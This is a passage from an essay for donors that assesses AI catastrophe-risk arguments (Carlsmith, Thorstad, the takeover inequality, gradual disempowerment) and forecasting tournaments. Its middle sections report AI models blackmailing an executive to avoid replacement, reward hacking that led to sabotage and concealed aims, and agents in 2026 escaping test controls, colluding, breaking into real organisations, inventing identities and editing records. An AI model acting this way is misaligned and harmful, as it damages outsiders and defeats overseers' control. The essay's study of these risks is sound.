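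That exchange is weak evidence, because a model can describe the right thing to do and still do something else when it is working towards a goal. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong. Thorstad's stronger point is that nobody has shown errors large enough to support the argument. An AI that cares slightly too much about green tea is technically misaligned, but an error that small wouldn't lead it to overthrow anyone.

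He also criticises a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which some people take as proof that AI systems will resist being switched off. In a simplified version of the result, an agent can end up in one of several states, including being switched off, and each state has some value to the agent. If there are five states and the values are shuffled among them, "off" gets the highest value in only a fifth of the shuffles. In the rest, the agent would rather stay on.

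Thorstad replies that training doesn't shuffle values at random. If he could either help an old lady across the street or rob her, he would help her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of ways to shuffle his values so that he prefers a crime, but it would not make him more likely to commit one.

He also imagines replacing "off" with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where an agent counts sheep and can never leave. The same counting now predicts that most agents will go to Dreamland. If that is right, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If a clever agent would recognize the trick and avoid Dreamland, then counting states is not a good guide to what it would do. A donor therefore seems to learn very little about real systems from the theorem.

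Carlsmith had already accepted part of this criticism. In a 2024 essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he agreed that what "most" possible motives would favour matters less once developers can select among them. After all, most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car. He also set out when trying to take over would be rational for an AI. His five factors fit roughly into one inequality:

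p(V − C) − (1 − p)F > B

Here p is the chance of success and V is how much the AI values the world it would then control. C is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there, F is how bad a failed attempt would be for it, and B is the value of its best plan without a takeover. Suppose B is 90, V is 100, F is 50 and the AI has no scruples, so C is zero. It will try only if its chance of success is above 93%. If C is 15, it won't try even when success is certain, because V minus C is then 85, which is less than B.

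Carlsmith concludes that the classic argument assumes a system so powerful that it could take over very easily, in many different ways. Such a system would be almost certain to succeed, and could probably find some route that doesn't conflict with its scruples. If takeover is harder, it is much less clear what the AI would do. This assumption makes the threat model more specific, because it specifies roughly how capable a dangerous system has to be, but it also means that the argument covers fewer systems than it first seemed to.

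None of this shows that the risk is negligible. When Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own estimates on a draft of Carlsmith's report, Thorstad gave a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be hard enough to build and a 0.5% chance that serious damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power. His total was about one in five million. With Carlsmith's 40% for each of those two steps, it would have been about 0.7%. Gaps in an argument are a good reason to doubt its conclusion, but odds as low as Thorstad's need a positive reason to expect that things will go well. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave 75% and 95% for the same two steps and 65% overall. The six steps show a donor where the three disagree, but they didn't bring the estimates closer together.

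### What the six steps suggest funding

Carlsmith says he isn't assessing ways to reduce the risk or comparing them with work on other problems, but his steps suggest some things donors could fund. If safe systems are hard to build, donors can fund research on training methods and on detecting a model's goals. To keep dangerous systems out of use, they can pay for independent testing. To keep a damaging system from gaining more power, they can support computer security and ways to monitor and shut down agents. The inequality adds another option, which is to raise B by making cooperation more attractive to the AI.

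The steps don't show whether to fund better training or better security first. Their probabilities are multiplied together, so cutting any one of them by a tenth cuts the total by a tenth, from 5.1% to about 4.6%. To choose, a donor would have to know what each improvement costs, which the steps don't include.

Carlsmith offers a useful test for research grants, which is whether less careful developers would adopt the safety method being funded. If a method is expensive or makes a system less capable, developers who use it fall behind those who don't. A grant for a method that only the most careful company would adopt may therefore do little to reduce the risk from the least careful one.

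### What happens when the inputs are uncertain

Carlsmith multiplied together one best guess for each step. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the grantmaker Future Fund, used the whole spread of guesses instead. The Future Fund had put the risk at about 15% if advanced AI is invented, and had said an estimate of 3% would greatly change its plans.

The essay's search of two online forums found eleven models with a clear chain of steps and a probability for each: Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it. That is very few worked-out scenarios for a cause that had already attracted hundreds of millions of dollars.

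Next, 42 people interested in AI risk answered a survey based on Carlsmith's six steps. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives 18.7%. The essay's simulation picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers, repeating this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while around 5% of them were 50% or higher. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying all n odds together, taking the nth root, and converting the result back into a probability.

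A smaller example shows why the two figures are so far apart. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and for each step, half of the experts estimate a 10% probability and half estimate 90%. Picking one estimate per step gives eight equally likely combinations.

| Answers picked | Number of combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two of 90%, one of 10% | 3 | 8.1% |
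| One of 90%, two of 10% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 1 | 0.1% |

The arithmetic mean is 12.5%, the same as the product of the three average answers (0.5³). But seven of the eight combinations are below that. One low answer makes the product low, and a high answer can't offset it, because multiplying by even 100% leaves the product unchanged. The geometric mean of the odds is about 3.2%.

An insurer that covered eight houses with these eight risks of fire should expect one fire, because the risks add up to 100%. If it set its premiums by the 3.2% figure, it would collect about a quarter of what it needed.

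A donor who maximises expected value is in the same position. If a grant would remove a fraction r of whatever risk there is, and the catastrophe would do harm H, the expected benefit is

r × H × (arithmetic mean of the risk)

assuming that r is the same whether the risk is high or low. The rare combinations with a very high risk account for most of the expected harm, so leaving them out would badly understate what the grant is worth. The simulation picks the answer to each step separately, so its arithmetic mean must also be close to 18.7%. The 1.6% summarises the same results in a different way, and for this donor it is the wrong summary. The essay itself says that most work that was cost-effective before its analysis would still be cost-effective afterwards.

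Even the 18.7% figure depends on how the simulation mixes people's answers. Someone who thinks safe AI is hard to build may also think that control is easy to lose, and keeping each person's answers together would raise the mean. When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, their average was 23.2%. All these figures measure only the opinions of 42 people who already cared about the subject.

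The essay is more useful for deciding what to study. It recommends that funders spend much more on finding out whether the true risk is low or high. Self-described experts differed most from the whole group on whether a damaging system would grow until humanity lost control. They put the probability at 76% on average, compared with 57% for the whole group. Thorstad and Kokotajlo also disagreed greatly about this step. A donor could fund experiments that measure how much money and computing power an AI agent can gain while competent people try to stop it.

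### Misuse is easier to model

Criminals' methods are already familiar, and AI mostly changes crimes they already commit. Police, insurers and security companies have records of cyberattacks, for example.

In 2025 the non-profit SaferAI used this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which contains nine models of different kinds of attack. The models break attacks into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. Human experts, along with language models playing the part of experts, estimated how AI would change the steps as it got better at two tests of hacking skill. In outline, the damage in a year is

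number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 groups each attack 20 times a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. Annual losses are then $50 million. If AI draws in 20 more groups, lets each group attack 30 times a year, and raises the success rate to 8%, losses nearly triple to $144 million, even though none of these changes is dramatic on its own.

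This comes much closer to the voice-fraud example. People can at least try to count each factor, and the model is wrong if AI gets better at the tests but successful attacks don't increase. The model also helps identify specific grants. Helping hospitals fix the weaknesses that attackers use most would lower the chance that an attack succeeds, and in the example, cutting that chance from 8% to 4% would halve the losses. Better reporting of attacks would improve the estimates.

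But the numbers are less solid than the formula makes them look. Translating a test score into a success rate against a real hospital still requires judgement. The records are also mostly about ordinary crime and contain little about catastrophic attacks, such as one that leaves a country without electricity for months. Biological attacks are rarer still, so a model with the same structure would rely mostly on guesses. Banks and large companies also already have good reasons to pay for their own protection, so a donor would need to find the victims who can't.

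### When no single event marks the catastrophe

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that involves no attack or rebellion by AI. Governments, companies and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. If AI takes over more of these roles, they need people less. Companies replace staff to keep up with competitors. Governments come to depend more on taxes from AI companies and less on taxes from wages, so they have less reason to listen to voters. People who have lost their economic importance then find it harder to change the rules. Some oil-rich states have shown a milder version of this, because a government that lives on oil revenue has little need to listen to its citizens.

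Every AI system in this story might do exactly what its owner wants. Carlsmith's six steps would not cover this scenario, since they require systems that seek power because something is wrong with their objectives. He did note that even a misaligned system might gain much of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services.

This threat model has a capability and a plausible chain of events, but no clear actor and no obvious moment to intervene. It is also hard to say what evidence would count against it. A falling share of income from wages would be as consistent with it as with a future in which people live comfortably on dividends or public payments and still control their governments. Thorstad, citing the philosopher Adam Bales, points out that "disempowerment" can mean several things, many of which fall well short of an existential catastrophe. This objection is especially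 relevant here because people could lose a great deal of influence without losing it permanently.

This description of how people could lose influence over governments and companies gives donors a reason to fund better measures of that influence and research on how to preserve it. It gives them much less reason to expect that technical work on misalignment would help, because AI that obeys its owners perfectly could still leave everyone else without power. It also doesn't show whether wider ownership of AI companies, new taxes or slower adoption would work best, and donors would still be unsure which of these to support even if they had a good measure of lost influence.

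## Which parts of the risk have been observed in AI systems

When Karnofsky and Tallinn argued over the Singularity Institute in 2011, nobody could name an AI system that had seriously worked against the people running it. Researchers have since deliberately provoked such behaviour, and in 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. Donors now have incidents they can count, but most of the evidence concerns the early steps towards a catastrophe, and there is much less about the later ones.

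### Experiments on misaligned behaviour

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known experiments in June 2025. Its researchers gave 16 language models from several companies roles at fictional firms, where the models could read and send email. In one scenario, the model had instructions to promote American industry. It then read emails showing that the firm was changing its strategy, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that this executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of runs, the Jerusalem Post reported, and several other companies' models behaved similarly.

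The researchers also tested a version in which the firm's goals matched the model's and nobody planned to replace it. No model tried blackmail, so the affair alone didn't prompt it. Explicit instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't end it. However, the researchers had written the scenario so that the model had few better ways to achieve its goals, and choices in real offices are rarely so clear-cut.

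Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those where it wrote that this was a test. A model that recognises a test may therefore look much safer than it is. By that autumn, this problem had made the scenarios almost useless for some newer models. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in a blog entry by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company left out the full results because the model often remarked that it was in a test, and the company didn't trust the results as a guide to real situations.

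According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and said it had removed the behaviour from newer models. If so, the models were continuing a familiar kind of story. The instrumental convergence thesis gives a different reason to expect the same behaviour, which is that staying switched on helps a system achieve almost any goal. The harm to the executive is the same under either explanation, but the remedies differ. Better training text could stop a model from imitating stories about evil AI, but it might do little about a system that had reasoned that avoiding replacement would help it achieve its goals.

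A second Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), looked at how ordinary training might produce a misaligned system. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score without doing the intended work. For example, a model asked to repair a program might instead make the test software report that everything passed. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks they knew it could cheat on. They then tested how it behaved in other situations.

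After the model learned to cheat on coding tests, it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When they asked about its goals, in about half its answers it reasoned about how to appear well behaved while hiding its real aims. It also cooperated with malicious actors. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* noted that nobody had trained or told the model to do any of this. Standard training on conversations made it behave well in chat but left much of the misbehaviour in place when it worked as an agent.

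The most useful finding for a funder was that the model's other misbehaviour largely disappeared when the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but presumably no longer associated cheating with being bad in general. A developer only has to add a few words to a prompt, so even careless companies might adopt this remedy, which was Carlsmith's test for a worthwhile safety method. The study can't show how often the problem arises by itself, because the researchers supplied the tricks and picked the tasks.

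### What the ape-language research warns about

Some researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, thought the field was drawing conclusions too quickly. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. They argued that the ape researchers had been too ready to see human traits in animals, relied on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for.

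Earlier research on chimpanzees illustrates the warning. A chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Enthusiasts thought she had invented a word, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that many of Nim's signs copied signs his teachers had just made.

Part of this criticism applies to the blackmail experiment. The word "blackmail" suggests that the model wanted to survive, when it may only have been following a plot the researchers had laid out. The criticism about relying on anecdotes applies less, because the researchers ran each scenario many times and included versions without the threat or the conflict. The November study was stronger still, since it compared versions of a model that differed in a single instruction during training. Neither study offers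 a theory that would let a donor predict which future model will misbehave, or how badly.

In a 2026 follow-up to the blackmail tests, Anthropic argued that case studies make abstract threat models easier to work on. Once somebody has seen an agent alter records or hide a code change, it said, developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. This is a good reason to collect cases, provided the failures found now resemble the ones that will matter later.

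The comparison between chimpanzees and AI agents is also limited. Washoe's signs mattered only for what she meant by them, but if an agent breaks into a company's database, the company has suffered a breach whatever was going on inside the agent. Motives still matter for forecasting what a more capable system would do, so Summerfield and colleagues' warning applies much more to those forecasts than to the damage an agent does.

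### The break-ins of 2026

The largest case was at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it in detail. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with some of its usual safeguards reduced. Agents running mainly on an unreleased model got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages and shared what they learned.

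The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said that none of this affected its customers' data.

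The agents were apparently trying to pass a test. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most agents already had the secret answer they needed, but they had read online that the grader would also check whether they had found it in the intended way, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include it, so the extra days of hacking didn't help them.

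Some of the agents' behaviour looks like early power-seeking. OpenAI reports that certain agents turned from their own tasks to collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This supports the second of Thorstad's three claims, that agents will pursue power because it is useful, but not the third, that they will pursue it until humanity loses control. The agents sought access to computers for the sake of a hacking test, and they often got in one another's way. One did recognise a problem with the attack, describing it as "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion went ahead.

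OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were misconfigured and had access.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and Anthropic later added that it had deleted records.
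- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library that programmers use. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, one of which gave the model access to a security company's database. Along the way it had tried and failed to get hold of money.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

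The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach at first hadn't noticed anything. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after failing to abort its task. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so Claude had no chance to do this kind of damage in them, and counting them makes the failure rate look lower than it is.

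### What the agents believed

In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, mainly because Claude had kept writing that everything around it was simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and admitted that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Those claims were close to the mistake Summerfield and colleagues had warned about, though here they made the model look better.

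Anthropic changed its mind after experiments in which researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Other copies of the model that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier part of the run were much more likely to identify the system as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and called this "biased reasoning". It also found "recklessness", a tendency to keep trying to finish a task even when this could cause harm.

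In July, Anthropic pointed out that the internal research model, the newest of the three, was the only one that stopped when it discovered its target was real. But when researchers applied the same method and reran parts of its transcript, the model kept attacking more often than not, so the good outcome may have been luck.

A simulated version of these incidents provides better evidence of improvement. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the later models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The later models did so only after correctly writing that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody knows whether they would do so less often on a real network.

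In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide evidence or work with other agents. AISI saw some of these behaviors in a separate case, a hacking exercise it ran 122 times with seven models in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents used accounts and materials it had left behind.

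The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. They occurred in one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs and in none of the 44 runs of the other five models. These aren't straightforward failure rates, because most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort and some later agents built on what they found.

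The test conditions also contributed a lot to this behaviour. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and deliberately allowed internet access. It hadn't told the agents what they mustn't do online, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to complete within its limits. Some agents went outside those limits even when they had everything they needed. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. That suspicion doesn't fit AISI very well, because it has no product to sell. AISI's own caveat is more important, which is that it couldn't tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

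Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) includes cases in which the model had not been told to break into anything. These partly answer a objection that critics could raise about hacking tests, that the agents merely overdid their instructions. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, writing "I may have information regarding this case". Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) adds that agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them. In other cases, Claude got around limits on data that required payment or a special key.

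Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact and considered them much less serious than the break-ins. A spam filter caught the false tip, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic almost three months later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). In these cases, as in the break-ins, Claude usually worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped, which Anthropic calls "persistence". Customers pay for the same trait when an agent finds its own way through a long task, so it may be hard to train out completely.

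Anthropic believes that its break-ins would not have happened if the test machines had been properly cut off from the internet, a fix that companies can pay for themselves. Its checks before release also gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Donors could fund outsiders to look for similar gaps in testing, and charity-funded researchers have already investigated the OpenAI case.

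### Biology and hacking skills

The best evidence on misuse in biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest and longest randomised trial of whether language models help novices in a physical laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus from genetic material. Half could use language models and the internet, and half could use only the internet.

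Only 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the central series of tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though chance could explain a gap of that size. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

These results are reassuring about novices in the summer of 2025, but the trial was too small to rule out a real effect. The percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. Today's models are also much more capable than those tested, and the trial didn't measure how much AI helps people with laboratory training.

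The effect was large on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to language models reached over 17% accuracy, compared with about 5% for those with ordinary internet access. The average score on one coding task rose from 0.17 to 0.78. The exception was long written answers about virology, where there was no real difference between the groups. A donor who looked only at computer-based tests would probably overestimate how much AI helps a beginner in a physical lab. Kapoor and Narayanan's proposed checks on materials would also apply to lab work.

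AI's hacking skills are further along. In ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret as proof. OpenAI's models had answered 700 of the 898 tasks (78%) correctly at least once. That figure combines successes across models and attempts, so a single model on a single attempt would score lower. Some answers may also have come from cheating, as the agents' behaviour in July suggests. The break-in at Hugging Face is stronger evidence than the score, because the agents found previously unknown flaws in systems that engineers were defending. Anthropic's models, by contrast, got into companies mostly through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

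Criminals and other attackers use these skills too. Anthropic (2026) describes cases of people misusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and argues that the danger comes less from new ways to break into software than from faster and broader attacks by people with fewer resources. These cases confirm that the misuse is real, but estimating the extra damage with a model like SaferAI's requires the numbers of attackers, attacks and successes across the whole economy, which one company's cases can't provide.

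### Which links are still missing

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts, is the best guide to what specialists agree on. It appeared in February, before most of the incidents. According to the report, current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but were improving at relevant skills such as working alone. The report also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use. It described no agreement on how likely a loss of control is.

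The incidents fit that judgement fairly well. OpenAI and AISI stopped their agents once they understood what was happening, in AISI's case within about an hour of raising the alarm. Noticing the problem could take much longer. OpenAI's agents had left their first unauthorised message in May, and Anthropic found its break-ins only by searching the records of completed runs, so it did not discover the January break-in until August. However, none of these agents tried hard to keep running after being discovered, so the ease of stopping them is weak evidence about how easily a system that did try could be stopped.

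No one has shown that a deployed model has lasting goals of its own. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it didn't believe Claude Mythos Preview had dangerous, coherent goals, although the model had been willing to misbehave to complete a task. Anthropic was judging its own product, which is a reason for some suspicion, but AISI independently reached a similar view of the Mythos 5 agent it had caught, concluding that the agent acted to finish its exercise. An agent like that has no reason to continue once the exercise is over. Carlsmith's later premises, in which the damage grows until nearly all of humanity loses power, require goals that last much longer.

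In the table, "observed in the world" means that the behaviour reached real people or organisations, even if it began during a test.

| Link | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents harm outsiders without instructions to do so | Observed in the world | Break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations |
| Agents gather access beyond their task and cooperate without permission | Observed in the world | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
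| An agent deceives real people to complete a task | Observed in the world | Fake identities in AISI's exercise; the attempt failed |
| Attackers use AI in real cyberattacks | Observed in the world | Anthropic's cases; total extra damage unknown |
| A model harms someone to avoid replacement | Shown only in tests | The blackmail scenarios of June 2025 |
| Learning to cheat leads to sabotage and hidden aims | Shown only in tests | The training study of November 2025 |
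| AI makes novices better at risky biology | Shown only in tests | Clear gains on computers; no clear gain in the laboratory |
| AI enables an attack that kills a large share of humanity | Still conjecture | No known case |
| A system pursues lasting goals of its own across many tasks | Still conjecture | No sign of it in the 2026 incidents |
| A system keeps its power while capable people try to remove it | Still conjecture | OpenAI and AISI stopped the agents they caught still running |
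| Humanity permanently loses control | Still conjecture | Depends on links that nobody has observed |

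## Whether the probability is known well enough to decide on a grant

AI agents have broken into companies' computer systems, but no AI system has come close to killing a large share of humanity, so nobody can estimate the chance of that by counting past cases. Growiec and Prettner list prominent people's guesses at the probability of an AI catastrophe, which range from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). If these guesses are uninformative, a donor can't use expected value to compare an AI grant with one for bed nets. But a donor who only has to choose between two grants may not need an exact probability.

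### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a probability should not be trusted without justification. If somebody announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. Forecasters can usually justify a probability with similar past cases, a theory or a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is available for extinction by AI.

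Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Choosing a class always takes some judgement, and it gets harder as events become more unusual, but even a country leaving the eurozone resembles other broken agreements. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

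A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often a huge one happens. Researchers can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide. The outcome of AI development depends on future inventions and on what governments do, and nobody has equations for those. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much less certain than anything in the asteroid calculation. These estimates also don't address loss of control.

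The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think a forecaster's success at predicting elections is not grounds for trusting that person's estimate of extinction by AI, just as it would not be grounds for trusting a prediction of alien landings.

They add that track records are very weak evidence of how well people judge rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is clearly better, but showing this from their track records would take an enormous number of forecasts.

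Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. The two differ only on events less likely than ε, which are one in a hundred, and G loses very little on each. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, F's average lead is around ε², or 1 in 10,000. Under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, it is around ε³, or one in a million. Luck also affects the scores. Over N forecasts, it shifts the average by roughly

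√(0.1/N)

and this has to be much smaller than F's lead before anyone can see the lead. N therefore has to be around 1/ε⁴, a hundred million, for the logarithmic score, and around 1/ε⁶, a trillion, for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare risks.

This conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions, nearly all about events that aren't rare. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true chance below 1%, about a thousand questions would usually be enough to show that F was better. That test could use bank failures and volcanic eruptions, for example. It still wouldn't show who is good at estimating the chance of extinction by AI, because that is a very different kind of event. The main problem is therefore the missing reference class, and the figure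 of a hundred million forecasts adds less to the argument than it seems to.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why estimates might be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in AI safety circles a high estimate can be a way to show commitment. Logarithmic scoring also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high. They don't examine why estimates might be too low, on the grounds that the burden of proof is on people who want governments to restrict freedom.

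Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of AI risk in public policy, because a government that limits what people may do should give them reasons they could accept. They say the forecasts may still help companies and other private decision-makers. A foundation that pays for a research fellowship limits nobody, so it can act on a controversial guess, just as it can fund an opera that most people would hate. This makes it legitimate for the foundation to use the estimate, but doesn't make the estimate more reliable. The objection still applies to a donor who pays for campaigns to restrict open models, because that donor is asking a government to act on the guess.

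### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and described it in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants were 80 "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years, and 89 specialists in AI or other possible causes of catastrophe. They made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and argued in teams. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to check the forecasts and pay the winners, so they rewarded people for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

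The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because a wrong forecast for 2100 won't embarrass them any time soon. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants blamed the format, in which they argued in written threads with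 mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a response.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out. Their median of 3% reflects what people already interested in these dangers tend to think, so a donor shouldn't treat it as the considered view of AI researchers in general.

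A separate survey of the public showed how much such answers can depend on the way the question is asked. When the organisers asked for a percentage, the median estimate of extinction risk was about 5%. When they asked for odds of "1 in" some number, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, because experts already had opinions and superforecasters were used to thinking in probabilities. This seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could matter.

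By 2025 the organisers could check the forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts had given 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought only 2.3% likely by then.

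Those misses are weak grounds for trusting the experts on extinction too. Across all the questions the organisers could check, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple forecast that nothing would change. People who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly.

The misses do give some reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate, because part of their doubt was about how soon powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters were far too sceptical about AI progress, most of the gap would remain.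 They mainly doubted that very capable AI would kill everyone, and the 2025 check didn't test that.

### What newer surveys add

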